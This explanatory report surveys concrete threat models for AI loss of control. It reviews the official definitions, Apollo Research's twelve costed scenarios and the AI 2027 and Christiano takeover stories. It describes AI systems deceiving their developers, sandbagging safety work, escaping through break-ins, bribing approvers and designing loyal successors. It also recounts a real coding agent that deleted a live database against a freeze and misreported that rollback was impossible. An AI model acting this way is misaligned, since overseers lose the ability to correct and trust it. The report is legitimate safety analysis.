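# Concrete threat models for AI loss of control, including cyber-offence scenarios

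## What do "threat model" and "loss of control" mean?

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The worry is almost as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to shape, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some find it plausible that it could end in human extinction, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

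Much of that dispute stays general. A threat model makes it concrete by describing how one particular harm could come about, including the actor, the route, the safeguards that fail and the outcome.

### From computer security to AI

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. *Threat modeling*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack on and the defence of something, such as a piece of data, an application or a whole system. In the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues reduce the practice to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

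A company that develops AI would answer the first question by listing its models' weights, its AI agents and the sandboxes where it tests them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds a copy can run it. They are probably the company's most valuable possession. Agents are AI models that take many steps on their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Sandboxes are computing environments closed off from other systems.

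The second question then has some unusual answers too. One is exfiltration, which means copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems without permission. Another is autonomous replication, where an AI system sets up and maintains working copies of itself without human help. A third is a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

In ordinary security work the attacker is a person, such as a stranger or a disloyal employee, but an AI model may be both the asset under guard and the attacker. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists AI models among possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled staff and industrial spies. Its definition of exfiltration also covers theft by "the model itself". The chapter uses the term "risk modelling" for specifying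 the pathways by which a risk might materialise. This is much the same as "threat modelling", a term the chapter avoids because it already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, used the term in a stricter sense in a talk in February 2021. The announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), describes a threat model as roughly a story that leads from today's world to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers can then judge a piece of research by asking how much less likely it makes that story.

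The slides for Shah's talk, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divide a threat model into two parts. A development model describes how people come to build the powerful system, and a risk model describes how that system leads to catastrophe. Shah leaves one out to show why both are necessary.

A "utility maximiser" is an imagined agent that always chooses the action that scores highest on some fixed measure. The concept includes a risk model, in which the agent seeks power, resources and its own survival as means to its goal. This is based on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. For example, an AI system whose goal is to keep a warehouse stocked can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown.

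Researchers dispute how far the thesis applies to real systems. Half of the threat model is missing, because nobody has explained how developers would end up with a utility maximiser, and Shah gives only a shrug emoticon for its likelihood. Possible remedies include making the agent optimise less hard, penalising large side effects, and having it learn its goal from human behaviour.

Examples based on real training methods, such as deep reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or text prediction, leave a different gap. Both methods could plausibly lead to powerful AI, but without an account of what would then go wrong, Shah has no remedies to offer.

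Shah proposed a candidate meant to supply both halves. Developers train neural networks on many tasks, and the networks pick up general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as the onset of a pandemic. The AI system reasons its way through the new circumstances and continues to have a large effect, but it no longer does what people want. Concrete research follows from this, such as searching in advance for situations where an AI system generalises badly, or having it fall back on a safe routine when conditions look unfamiliar. But Shah concluded in 2021 that the field had no compelling examples of such two-part threat models. Five years later, Bengio and colleagues still counted a "lack of detailed threat modelling" among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

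### Two official definitions and a deleted database

Governments now use the phrase "loss of control" in rules and reports, but not always with the same meaning. In the EU code, it means the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI model. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow it must always assess four risks, including loss of control and offensive cyber capability. A scenario in which an AI system breaks into computers in order to escape would fall under both.

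The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used a stricter definition, under which AI systems had to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions and found that they classify a real past case differently.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, but the agent ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then replied, incorrectly, that a rollback (restoring an earlier version) would not work. Lemkin tried one by hand and recovered the data (Fortune, 2025).

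Stix and colleagues argue that this case counts as loss of control under the European wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system. Even an AI system that cheats on a test to get a high score might qualify under that wording. The original case does not count under the 2025 report's wording, because regaining control was simple.

The contrast depends on reading the European sentence by itself. The European Commission text also requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, and harm to one customer's database would hardly meet that requirement. The text mentions irreversibility too, but only as a factor that makes a risk more serious, so a provider may have to assess a loss-of-control risk even if people could eventually recover.

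The 2026 edition of the international report moved part of the way towards this view. It now describes scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had complained that the older wording left unclear whether loss of control included disasters that people can reverse, but only with terrible losses. The new wording includes them. The Lemkin database case doesn't count as loss of control under either edition.

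Under the international definition, loss of control means that a system is outside "anyone's control". If a criminal gang steals a model's weights and runs the model, that is a grave security failure, but it is loss of control in this sense only if the gang cannot control the model either.

### How control goes, and whose fault it is

People can lose control of AI in two ways. In active loss of control, the AI works against oversight, for example by concealing what it does or by disabling the software that monitors it. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, even though the AI doesn't resist. For example, a tax authority could let AI systems run its assessments for fifteen years. It would still be able to switch them off, but nobody might dare to because the officials who knew how to do the job had retired.

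The European definition could cover the tax authority, although the sources of risk listed beside it, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, mostly suggest active loss of control. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and discuss over-reliance elsewhere. Stix and colleagues set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain for their method. Passive scenarios may therefore be scarce in the literature partly because of how researchers drew the boundary.

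Threats can also be distinguished by their cause. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment can arise without anyone being careless, as in an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, competently pursuing the wrong goal.

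Stix and colleagues add the "pure malfunction", a failure that involves no unintended aim. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records what looks like one. In April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company whose software runs rental businesses, causing a 30-hour outage. Lemkin's case is harder to classify. The agent produced text about having "panicked", but a model's description of its own motives is weak evidence, and Lemkin could not tell whether the false statement about the rollback was a fabrication or the result of ignorance. The difference matters for prevention because, as Stix and colleagues point out, even a complete solution to misalignment would not prevent pure malfunctions. They think either misalignment or a malfunction could set off a loss of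 control once AI systems have enough access and ability.

These categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a "malfunction", yet they allow that somebody might deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which begins as misuse. Google DeepMind, as RBC-Ukraine reported in April 2025, sorts the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from many actors together, with no single one at fault. Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. That goes too far for this report, because whether a person or the AI system is in control determines whom the defenders have to stop. A good scenario can record when control passes from one to the other.

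### Three degrees

Since the official definitions cover such a wide range of outcomes, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on a survey of published scenarios:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
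- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as harm can be, with human extinction as the standard example.

The degrees of loss of control differ in severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt any process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. Persistence also differs from speed. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds it took to delete the PocketOS data, but the harm didn't keep spreading afterwards.

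Stix and colleagues set the upper limit of deviation at a cost of about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more. The choice is debatable because the same assessment set the threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million. A $500 million blackout caused by an AI system would therefore have been a national-level event under the 2011 assessment, but Stix and colleagues would class it as a deviation. They also use a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their numbers cannot identify an event that is mild but very hard to stop. They warn that the boundaries are not exact, and the three degrees are best used as a rough vocabulary.

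### What makes a scenario concrete

Stix and colleagues count a scenario as concrete if it explains in some detail how events lead to the outcome and describes the outcome well enough for someone to estimate the harm. They acknowledge that extinction scenarios easily meet the second condition, even when they barely explain how extinction would come about, because the extent of the harm is clear.

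According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the chance to do so. Combining these requirements with the security engineer's interest in defences gives six parts that a scenario should contain. The Replit case shows how these parts apply to a real event.

| Part | What the scenario must specify | The Replit case, July 2025 |
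|---|---|---|
| System | Which AI system, with what abilities and aims | A commercial coding agent |
| Opportunity | The access and permissions it has or could obtain | The power to change a live database |
| Route | The steps that lead from access to harm | Commands run without human approval |
| Failed safeguard | What should have stopped it, and why it did not | A freeze that did not bind the agent; Replit separated development and live databases only afterwards |
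| Harm | Who suffers, and how much | One customer's business records, for a short time |
| Reason it cannot be reversed | Why people cannot regain control | None: the rollback worked |

The last row distinguishes an accident from a catastrophe, and it is the hardest to fill in. The entry might be that copies of the system are running on machines nobody can find, or that the system has started something that no longer needs it, such as an epidemic. In a passive scenario, it might be that hospitals and power grids would fail without the AI. People can check each of these claims, and each calls for a different defence.

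## Which concrete scenarios have been published, and where do they end?

Few published scenarios have a definite ending. Stix and colleagues read 130 works for Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 described an outcome clearly enough for them to estimate the harm, and they based their three degrees of loss of control on those 12.

The reading list of Stix and colleagues includes academic papers, think-tank reports, government publications and the safety policies of AI companies. They chose works that consider where AI progress may lead, then added some that they came across while reading. They did not estimate how likely any scenario is. The number of scenarios of each kind does not indicate likelihood either, because it mostly reflects what researchers have chosen to write about.

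### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues first looked for causal detail. They counted a passage as a scenario if it narrated the events that lead to an outcome or gave a detailed logical argument for how an AI system could cause it. An argument without a story could qualify, such as one by the philosopher Leonard Dung that consists of five premises and a conclusion.

Stix and colleagues then filtered for loss of control by comparing each scenario with four definitions, because most authors had not used the phrase. They kept the forty scenarios that fitted at least one definition. Two of the definitions came from the EU code and the 2025 international report. A third, from the *Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 statement of research priorities, is almost identical to the international report's. The fourth, from a US Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act,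 is very broad and covers even an AI system that behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

In the last filtering step, Stix and colleagues kept a scenario if they could match its outcome to an existing cost estimate or make a rough estimate themselves. This step removed 28 scenarios, some because the uncertainty was too large for a single figure to be meaningful.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks.

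### The twelve

Four of the twelve scenarios end in human extinction. Two end in the disruption of critical infrastructure and two in engineered pandemics. The other four end in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people, one each.

The scenarios come from only eight works. *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025), by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND, contains three. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks to society from AI by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, contains another three. Two of the *TASRA* scenarios are the best and worst endings of a single story, in which a "production web" of automated companies keeps operating after people need it to stop.

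The remaining works contribute one scenario each. Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2025) and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* are general arguments, while *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a book-like narrative. Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen wrote a 2024 report on why misalignment may be the default result of training powerful AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, is a research paper on AI systems that learn the wrong goal.

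The costs in the table are those of Stix and colleagues. The scores follow from their formula, explained below.

| Source | Route | End state | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | An AI that finds people an impediment releases biological weapons | Extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
| Dung | A five-premise argument, with no story | Permanent disempowerment, most likely through extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
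| Carlsmith | An argument about AI systems that seek power | Disempowerment, with extinction as one way it could happen | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
| Critch and Russell, production web (worst case) | People fail to organise against the automated companies in time | Extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
| Bengio, Cohen and colleagues | An AI secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus | Mass deaths in the months or years before a vaccine is ready | $120 trillion | 96 |
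| Critch and Russell, production web (best case) | People agree to shut the automated companies down | Decades of economic dislocation, possibly famine | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Barnett and Gillen | An AI escapes, copies itself around the world and helps terrorists make biological weapons | A world in chaos | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Kalra and Boudreaux, "CyberChain Reaction" | A cyber-defence AI treats human delay as a risk and locks administrators out | Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl; recovery is slow | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
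| Kalra and Boudreaux, war | A military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones | Arms race, skirmishes and disrupted trade | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Kalra and Boudreaux, blackout | AI systems cut power to balance the grid, then block human intervention | Failing public services and unrest | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Critch and Russell, email helper | An email assistant slowly changes how people write to each other | Widespread anxiety and distrust | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
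| Shah and colleagues | A coding AI runs illicit copies of itself and steals money | Bribed people approve its work; opponents face harassment | $3 billion | 64 |

Most of the scenarios have several causes that trigger one another. Stix and colleagues could not separate these causes consistently, so they sorted the scenarios by outcome. Sorting this way makes cyber operations look rarer than they are in these scenarios. Only one is classed as a cybersecurity incident, but Barnett and Gillen's AI also escapes through security flaws, and the "CyberChain Reaction" begins with network-defence software. An organisation deciding which routes to close would need the same twelve scenarios sorted by route.

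The sorting by degree is shaky too. The four extinction scenarios count as strict loss of control and the other eight as bounded, which means that people can eventually contain the harm. But in four of those eight, the passage Stix and colleagues quote ends before anyone contains the harm. The war story ends with control slipping "from human hands". Barnett and Gillen leave the world in chaos, and Stix and colleagues assume that this would cost about as much as COVID-19. They conclude that researchers mostly have bounded loss of control in mind, but for these four scenarios the label depends on an assumed cost.

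### A scale from one dollar to extinction

To compare the scenarios on one graph, Stix and colleagues convert each cost into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The logarithm is the number of times one must multiply a dollar by ten to reach the cost. A loss of $1 scores 0, while a loss of $550 trillion, roughly their price for human extinction, has a logarithm of about 14.74 and scores 100.

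Stix and colleagues put the cost of the least costly scenario at $30 billion. The base-10 logarithm of that figure is about 10.48, which gives a score of about 71 (100 × 10.48 / 14.74). The $1.4 billion threshold for a national-level event in the United States has a logarithm of about 9.15 and a score of about 62. The gap seems comfortable, since every scenario costs at least twenty times as much as the threshold.

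However, none of the twelve cost estimates in Stix and colleagues' appendix is $30 billion. The two lowest are $6.32 billion a year for the email helper and $3 billion for the coding AI, which score about 66 and 64. None of the twelve falls below the threshold, but the coding AI's estimate is only about twice the threshold, and it is a guess at what "billions of dollars" means. This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that researchers do not use "loss of control" for events below the threshold.

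A logarithmic scale is reasonable for costs that range from billions to hundreds of trillions, but it makes huge differences look small. Every tenfold increase adds just under 7 points. Losses too small to count as national-level events take up the lower 62 points, which leaves 38 for everything from there to the end of humanity. The pandemic in Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' scenario scores 96, very close to extinction on the graph, although Stix and colleagues assume that it kills between 25% and 35% of the world's population, or 2 to 2.8 billion people.

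The scoring also makes uncertainty look smaller. To estimate the cost of the "CyberChain Reaction", Stix and colleagues imagine a hurricane hitting the whole United States at once. The cost is $1.28 trillion if the hurricane is as destructive as Sandy was in New York and New Jersey in 2012, and $25.4 trillion if it is as destructive as Maria was in Puerto Rico in 2017. The high estimate is twenty times the low one, but their scores differ by only 9 points.

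The top of the scale is an average of two rough figures. One is the legal scholar Richard Posner's 2004 estimate of $600 trillion, which values a life at $50,000. The other is $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world. The pandemic's cost is also calculated at $50,000 a life. At $500,000 a life, the pandemic would cost $1.2 quadrillion and score above 100, the score meant to represent extinction.

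### The blackout

Kalra and Boudreaux published their scenarios in July 2025 in the newsletter of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

In the blackout scenario, American utilities hand over more and more control of the electricity grid to increasingly powerful AI systems. The systems turn out to be optimising for the wrong target and start balancing the grid by cutting people off. As this becomes less effective, they make the blackouts longer and more frequent. Infrastructure fails and the public panics. People buy batteries, which adds to the demand the systems are trying to reduce, so the systems take control of power plants and throttle battery production.

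By 2028 some of the AI systems block human intervention entirely, and governments lose control of energy supplies. China accuses the United States of unleashing destabilising AI and threatens to intervene. The systems target military bases, which they class as inefficient users of power. Countries eventually remove AI from their critical infrastructure, but public services get worse and unrest grows.

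This story does not require an AI system to be hostile or superintelligent. The loss of control is passive at first, as the utilities hand control over, and active later, when the systems resist. The batteries are the most convincing detail because they show how sensible reactions by ordinary people could make things worse. It is unclear how software that runs a grid could slow down a battery factory. The scenario also does not explain how the systems keep engineers out, which is the step that turns an expensive accident into a loss of control.

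Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, used game theory to study what happens as more participants in an electrical grid adopt AI. They found that AI could make the grid less efficient if enough participants use it, their actions are unconstrained, and clearly inefficient decisions are possible. This supports the early part of the story, in which badly constrained AI harms a grid, and suggests limiting what the systems may do as a remedy. It is not evidence that the systems would shut people out.

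The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, doubts in its *Q&A* on loss of control that control would vanish overnight in a dramatic grid blackout. The blackouts Kalra and Boudreaux describe build up more gradually, so the two accounts are more alike than they seem.

To estimate the scenario's cost, Stix and colleagues had to supply their own assumption that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the EU goes unmet for three months. They also assumed that each missing megawatt-hour costs $10,000 to $15,000. The low case is 82 million megawatt-hours at $10,000 each, or $0.82 trillion (the appendix misprints this as billion). The high case is $3.69 trillion, and the average is $2.26 trillion. The estimate leaves out the threatened Chinese intervention, which could easily become the most expensive part.

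### The coding AI that wanted approval

The scenario that Stix and colleagues class as a cybersecurity incident dates from 2022. Shah and colleagues wrote it to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, which is also how the agent that ignored the moved coin failed.

A company trains an AI to write software. Human programmers compare its proposed changes and click "merge" on the good ones. The company also gives the AI internet access so it can look things up. The product is a great success, and the AI moves on from fixing bugs to suggesting whole new applications.

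The AI has actually learned to want people to click "merge". Until now, writing useful code has been the best way to get them to do so. But it has read a lot online, and it comes to understand that it is a neural network and that its overseers would shut it down if it did anything catastrophic.

Once the AI is confident that nobody will notice, it breaks into other computers and runs illicit copies of itself on them. The copies steal billions of dollars from financial systems, and the AI uses the money to bribe people to approve its changes, whatever they contain. It empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it and harasses them wherever they go online. Shah and colleagues add that a more ambitious AI might wait until it had the technology to take over the world, which would get it even more clicks.

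Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The story is fairly complete as a threat model. It identifies the system and explains where the bad goal came from, why testing missed it, and why people struggle to regain control. The break-in is the least developed part, described in a single sentence.

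This scenario also shows the biggest weakness in the scoring, which uses a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so all twelve points lie on a diagonal line. Stix and colleagues argue that longer-lasting harm costs more, citing evidence from power cuts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises. But cost depends on many things besides duration. The coding AI has copies on other people's computers, a fund for bribes and a way to punish its opponents, and nobody has stopped it by the end of the story. It should rank among the most persistent of the twelve, but it ranks last because the theft is worth only about $3 billion.

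Persistence can also depend on factors that have little to do with the damage. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that US officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system, even a moderately dangerous one on hardware they had identified. Stix and colleagues say they would welcome better measures and suggest future research on scenarios in which severity and persistence diverge. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, avoids the problem by sorting scenarios first by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

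### Endings without a price

The price filter favours extinction scenarios, and Stix and colleagues concede that this may distort their results. Four of the twelve scenarios are classed as extinction, and two of those are the general arguments by Dung and Carlsmith. Both arguments are about disempowerment, meaning that humanity can no longer decide its own future. They passed the filter because Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment and Carlsmith considers it a salient one.

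There is no agreed monetary value for disempowerment that leaves people alive, and Stix and colleagues exclude it from their scope. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing influence little by little as AI takes over their roles in society. It is one of the 130 works that Stix and colleagues reviewed, but none of the twelve scenarios comes from it.

The email helper scenario shows that a slow, undramatic harm can qualify if someone quantifies it. Stix and colleagues assumed that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder rises by one percentage point, and multiplied the 2.74 million additional people by $2,305 a year in medical costs. Whether this is loss of control is debatable, since nothing in the story suggests that the makers could not have switched the assistant off.

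Leaving out gradual scenarios matters because some researchers consider them the main danger. Boudreaux, who co-wrote the blackout scenario, has since worked on how AI could erode people's ability to make their own decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose that ability. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many factors rather than a single event. Such an outcome could be worse than most of the twelve scenarios, but its cost would be very hard to estimate.

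The survey is also a year old. It does not include "Robot Insurgency", an October 2025 exercise in which RAND imagined AI taking control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption caused by AI, a category with only one scenario in the survey. In June 2026, Apollo Research itself published a map of routes to loss of control that start with the use of AI in AI research.

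When Shah and colleagues wrote the coding AI's story in 2022, breaking into outside computers was its most speculative step. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that nothing on the scale of the twelve scenarios had yet happened, but the following July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) dismiss talk of an imminent AI apocalypse but describe the attack as the most notable in a series of cybersecurity incidents.

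## How do the full-length takeover stories unfold?

A few writers have written stories that follow a loss of control from the present day to the end. Paul Christiano sketched two endings in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and later that year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares told the story of an AI called Sable in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Boaz Barak added a set of scenarios in July 2026 with *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* In some of these stories people lose control within a few months, and in others nobody could say when it happened.

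### A whimper and a bang

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity. His first scenario starts from a mismatch between what people can measure and what they want. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But Bob can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can check that quickly. Machine learning makes the first kind of task much easier but helps far less with the second.

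AI systems pursue measurable targets on society's behalf, and the targets slowly diverge from what people meant by them. A police force that wants fewer complaints ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers only make them believe that their money is having an effect. For a while people notice such problems and correct the targets. Then the corrections become too complicated for people to reason about, and they automate those too. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

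Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Many reasonable decisions together make it possible, rather than any single one.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano said people couldn't reverse the loss of control once they noticed it, because the automated system would by then be much more powerful than humans, who would have no other options. Almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would be AI systems that did not want the change rolled back. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that the most likely risk scenarios involve a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. The loss of control is therefore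 passive for most of the story and becomes active at the end.

The second ending requires AI systems that understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to a goal. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, since pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such a system. It could be common, because many goals lead to influence-seeking and the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might acquire roughly the right aims before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be useful. Overall, Christiano found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

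At first the AI systems do useful work, though now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. If people handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of the danger. Dependence grows until humanity could not recover if many automated systems failed together. At that point people have lost control, although nothing visible has happened yet. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off the "bang", a cascade of failures, and influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. In a bloodless version, military leaders issue an order and find that it has no effect.

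Readers of *What failure looks like* objected most to the moment of betrayal. One argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. This reader added that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, and the world might not recover, but that doesn't make it likely. Another reader replied that something similar did happen in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords without much coordination. The first reader then narrowed the objection, saying that AI systems about as powerful as today's companies would struggle to cause a catastrophe if other systems opposed them, but that systems as powerful as countries could do it fairly easily. The second ending therefore depends on how much power individual systems hold before the crisis.

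Another complaint was that the post sounded too mild. A Vox article had presented the first ending as human irrelevance rather than extinction, and a commenter objected that robot armies would still take over in the end. Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of the second ending, and conceded that the first is misleading about pace. The slow decline might look brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so after things went wrong. He had focused on the decline because it was the last period when anyone could have prevented the outcome. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

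### AI 2027 and the vote

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings. People stay in control in the "slowdown" ending but lose control in the "race" ending, which the authors thought more likely.

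A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. A speed-up of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress on AI algorithms in a week as it otherwise would in a week and a half.

| Model | Date in the story | Ability | Research speed-up | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | A capable but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 | Often tells researchers what they want to hear |
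| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost as good as top research engineers | 3 | Mostly as intended |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Better than any human coder | 4, then 10 by June | Wants to look good to OpenBrain |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better than any human AI researcher | About 50 | Knowingly works against OpenBrain |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far beyond the best human AI researchers | Not stated | Serves Agent-4 |

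China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027, which brings its leading company, DeepCent, within a couple of months of OpenBrain. Fear of DeepCent drives most of the later decisions.

Agent-4 develops goals that nobody intended. OpenBrain mostly rewards it for succeeding at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the process cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. Because knowledge and influence are useful for most goals (instrumental convergence), Agent-4 has reason to seek them as means, and it gradually comes to pursue them for their own sake.

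OpenBrain's tests suggest that Agent-4 is holding back on some safety research, and tools that read its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but the evidence is inconclusive. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee with the company to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is ambiguous and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

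Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November Agent-5 is working inside the company. China's leader, alarmed by the evidence of misalignment, offers large concessions for a pause, but the US president turns them down. In December senior officials consult Agent-5 for hours a day. It could perhaps attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it relies on good advice, lobbying and favours instead. AI 2027 puts the end of any plausible human control at about this point.

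The following years seem to go very well. Agent-5 becomes publicly available in 2028, and new medicines arrive every week. The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries create special zones where AI directs the construction of factories. By the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two misaligned AIs reach a real compromise and propose a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them. In 2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

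This story covers the six parts of a threat model more fully than most. The committee is the safeguard that fails. OpenBrain's monitoring produces a warning, but the committee's ten members, who have the authority to act on it, decide not to. By then OpenBrain has also mistakenly trusted Agent-4 with the company's cybersecurity, which makes the committee's decision to keep trusting it harder to reverse.

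### The steps that critics doubt

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of the same podcast, the interviewer Daniel Filan asked Lifland why Agent-4 doesn't escape from its developer. Lifland thinks escape would usually be a bad move for a misaligned AI, though many people assume such an AI would want to escape. The leading companies control most of the world's advanced chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AI systems still inside them, and people might unite against it if they noticed. An AI that stays can end up directing the company and then the government. Lifland thinks the case for escaping is strongest when an AI is about to be replaced and cannot pass its goals on to its successor.

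It is harder to believe that Agent-4 could pass on those goals. OpenBrain's researchers fail to give Agent-4 the aims they want, yet Agent-4 succeeds with Agent-5 more or less at the first attempt. Lifland's main explanation is that Agent-4 can put in far more effort. It runs as 300,000 copies at many times human speed, which he guesses amounts to at least a thousand times as much high-quality thought as human researchers could supply. It might also be easier for an AI to hand on goals it already has than for people to instil different ones. Both explanations are guesses, and the first assumes that more labour can solve a problem the authors describe as partly philosophical. In the story, Agent-4 avoids the philosophical part by giving Agent-5 one crude goal and leaving the details for later.

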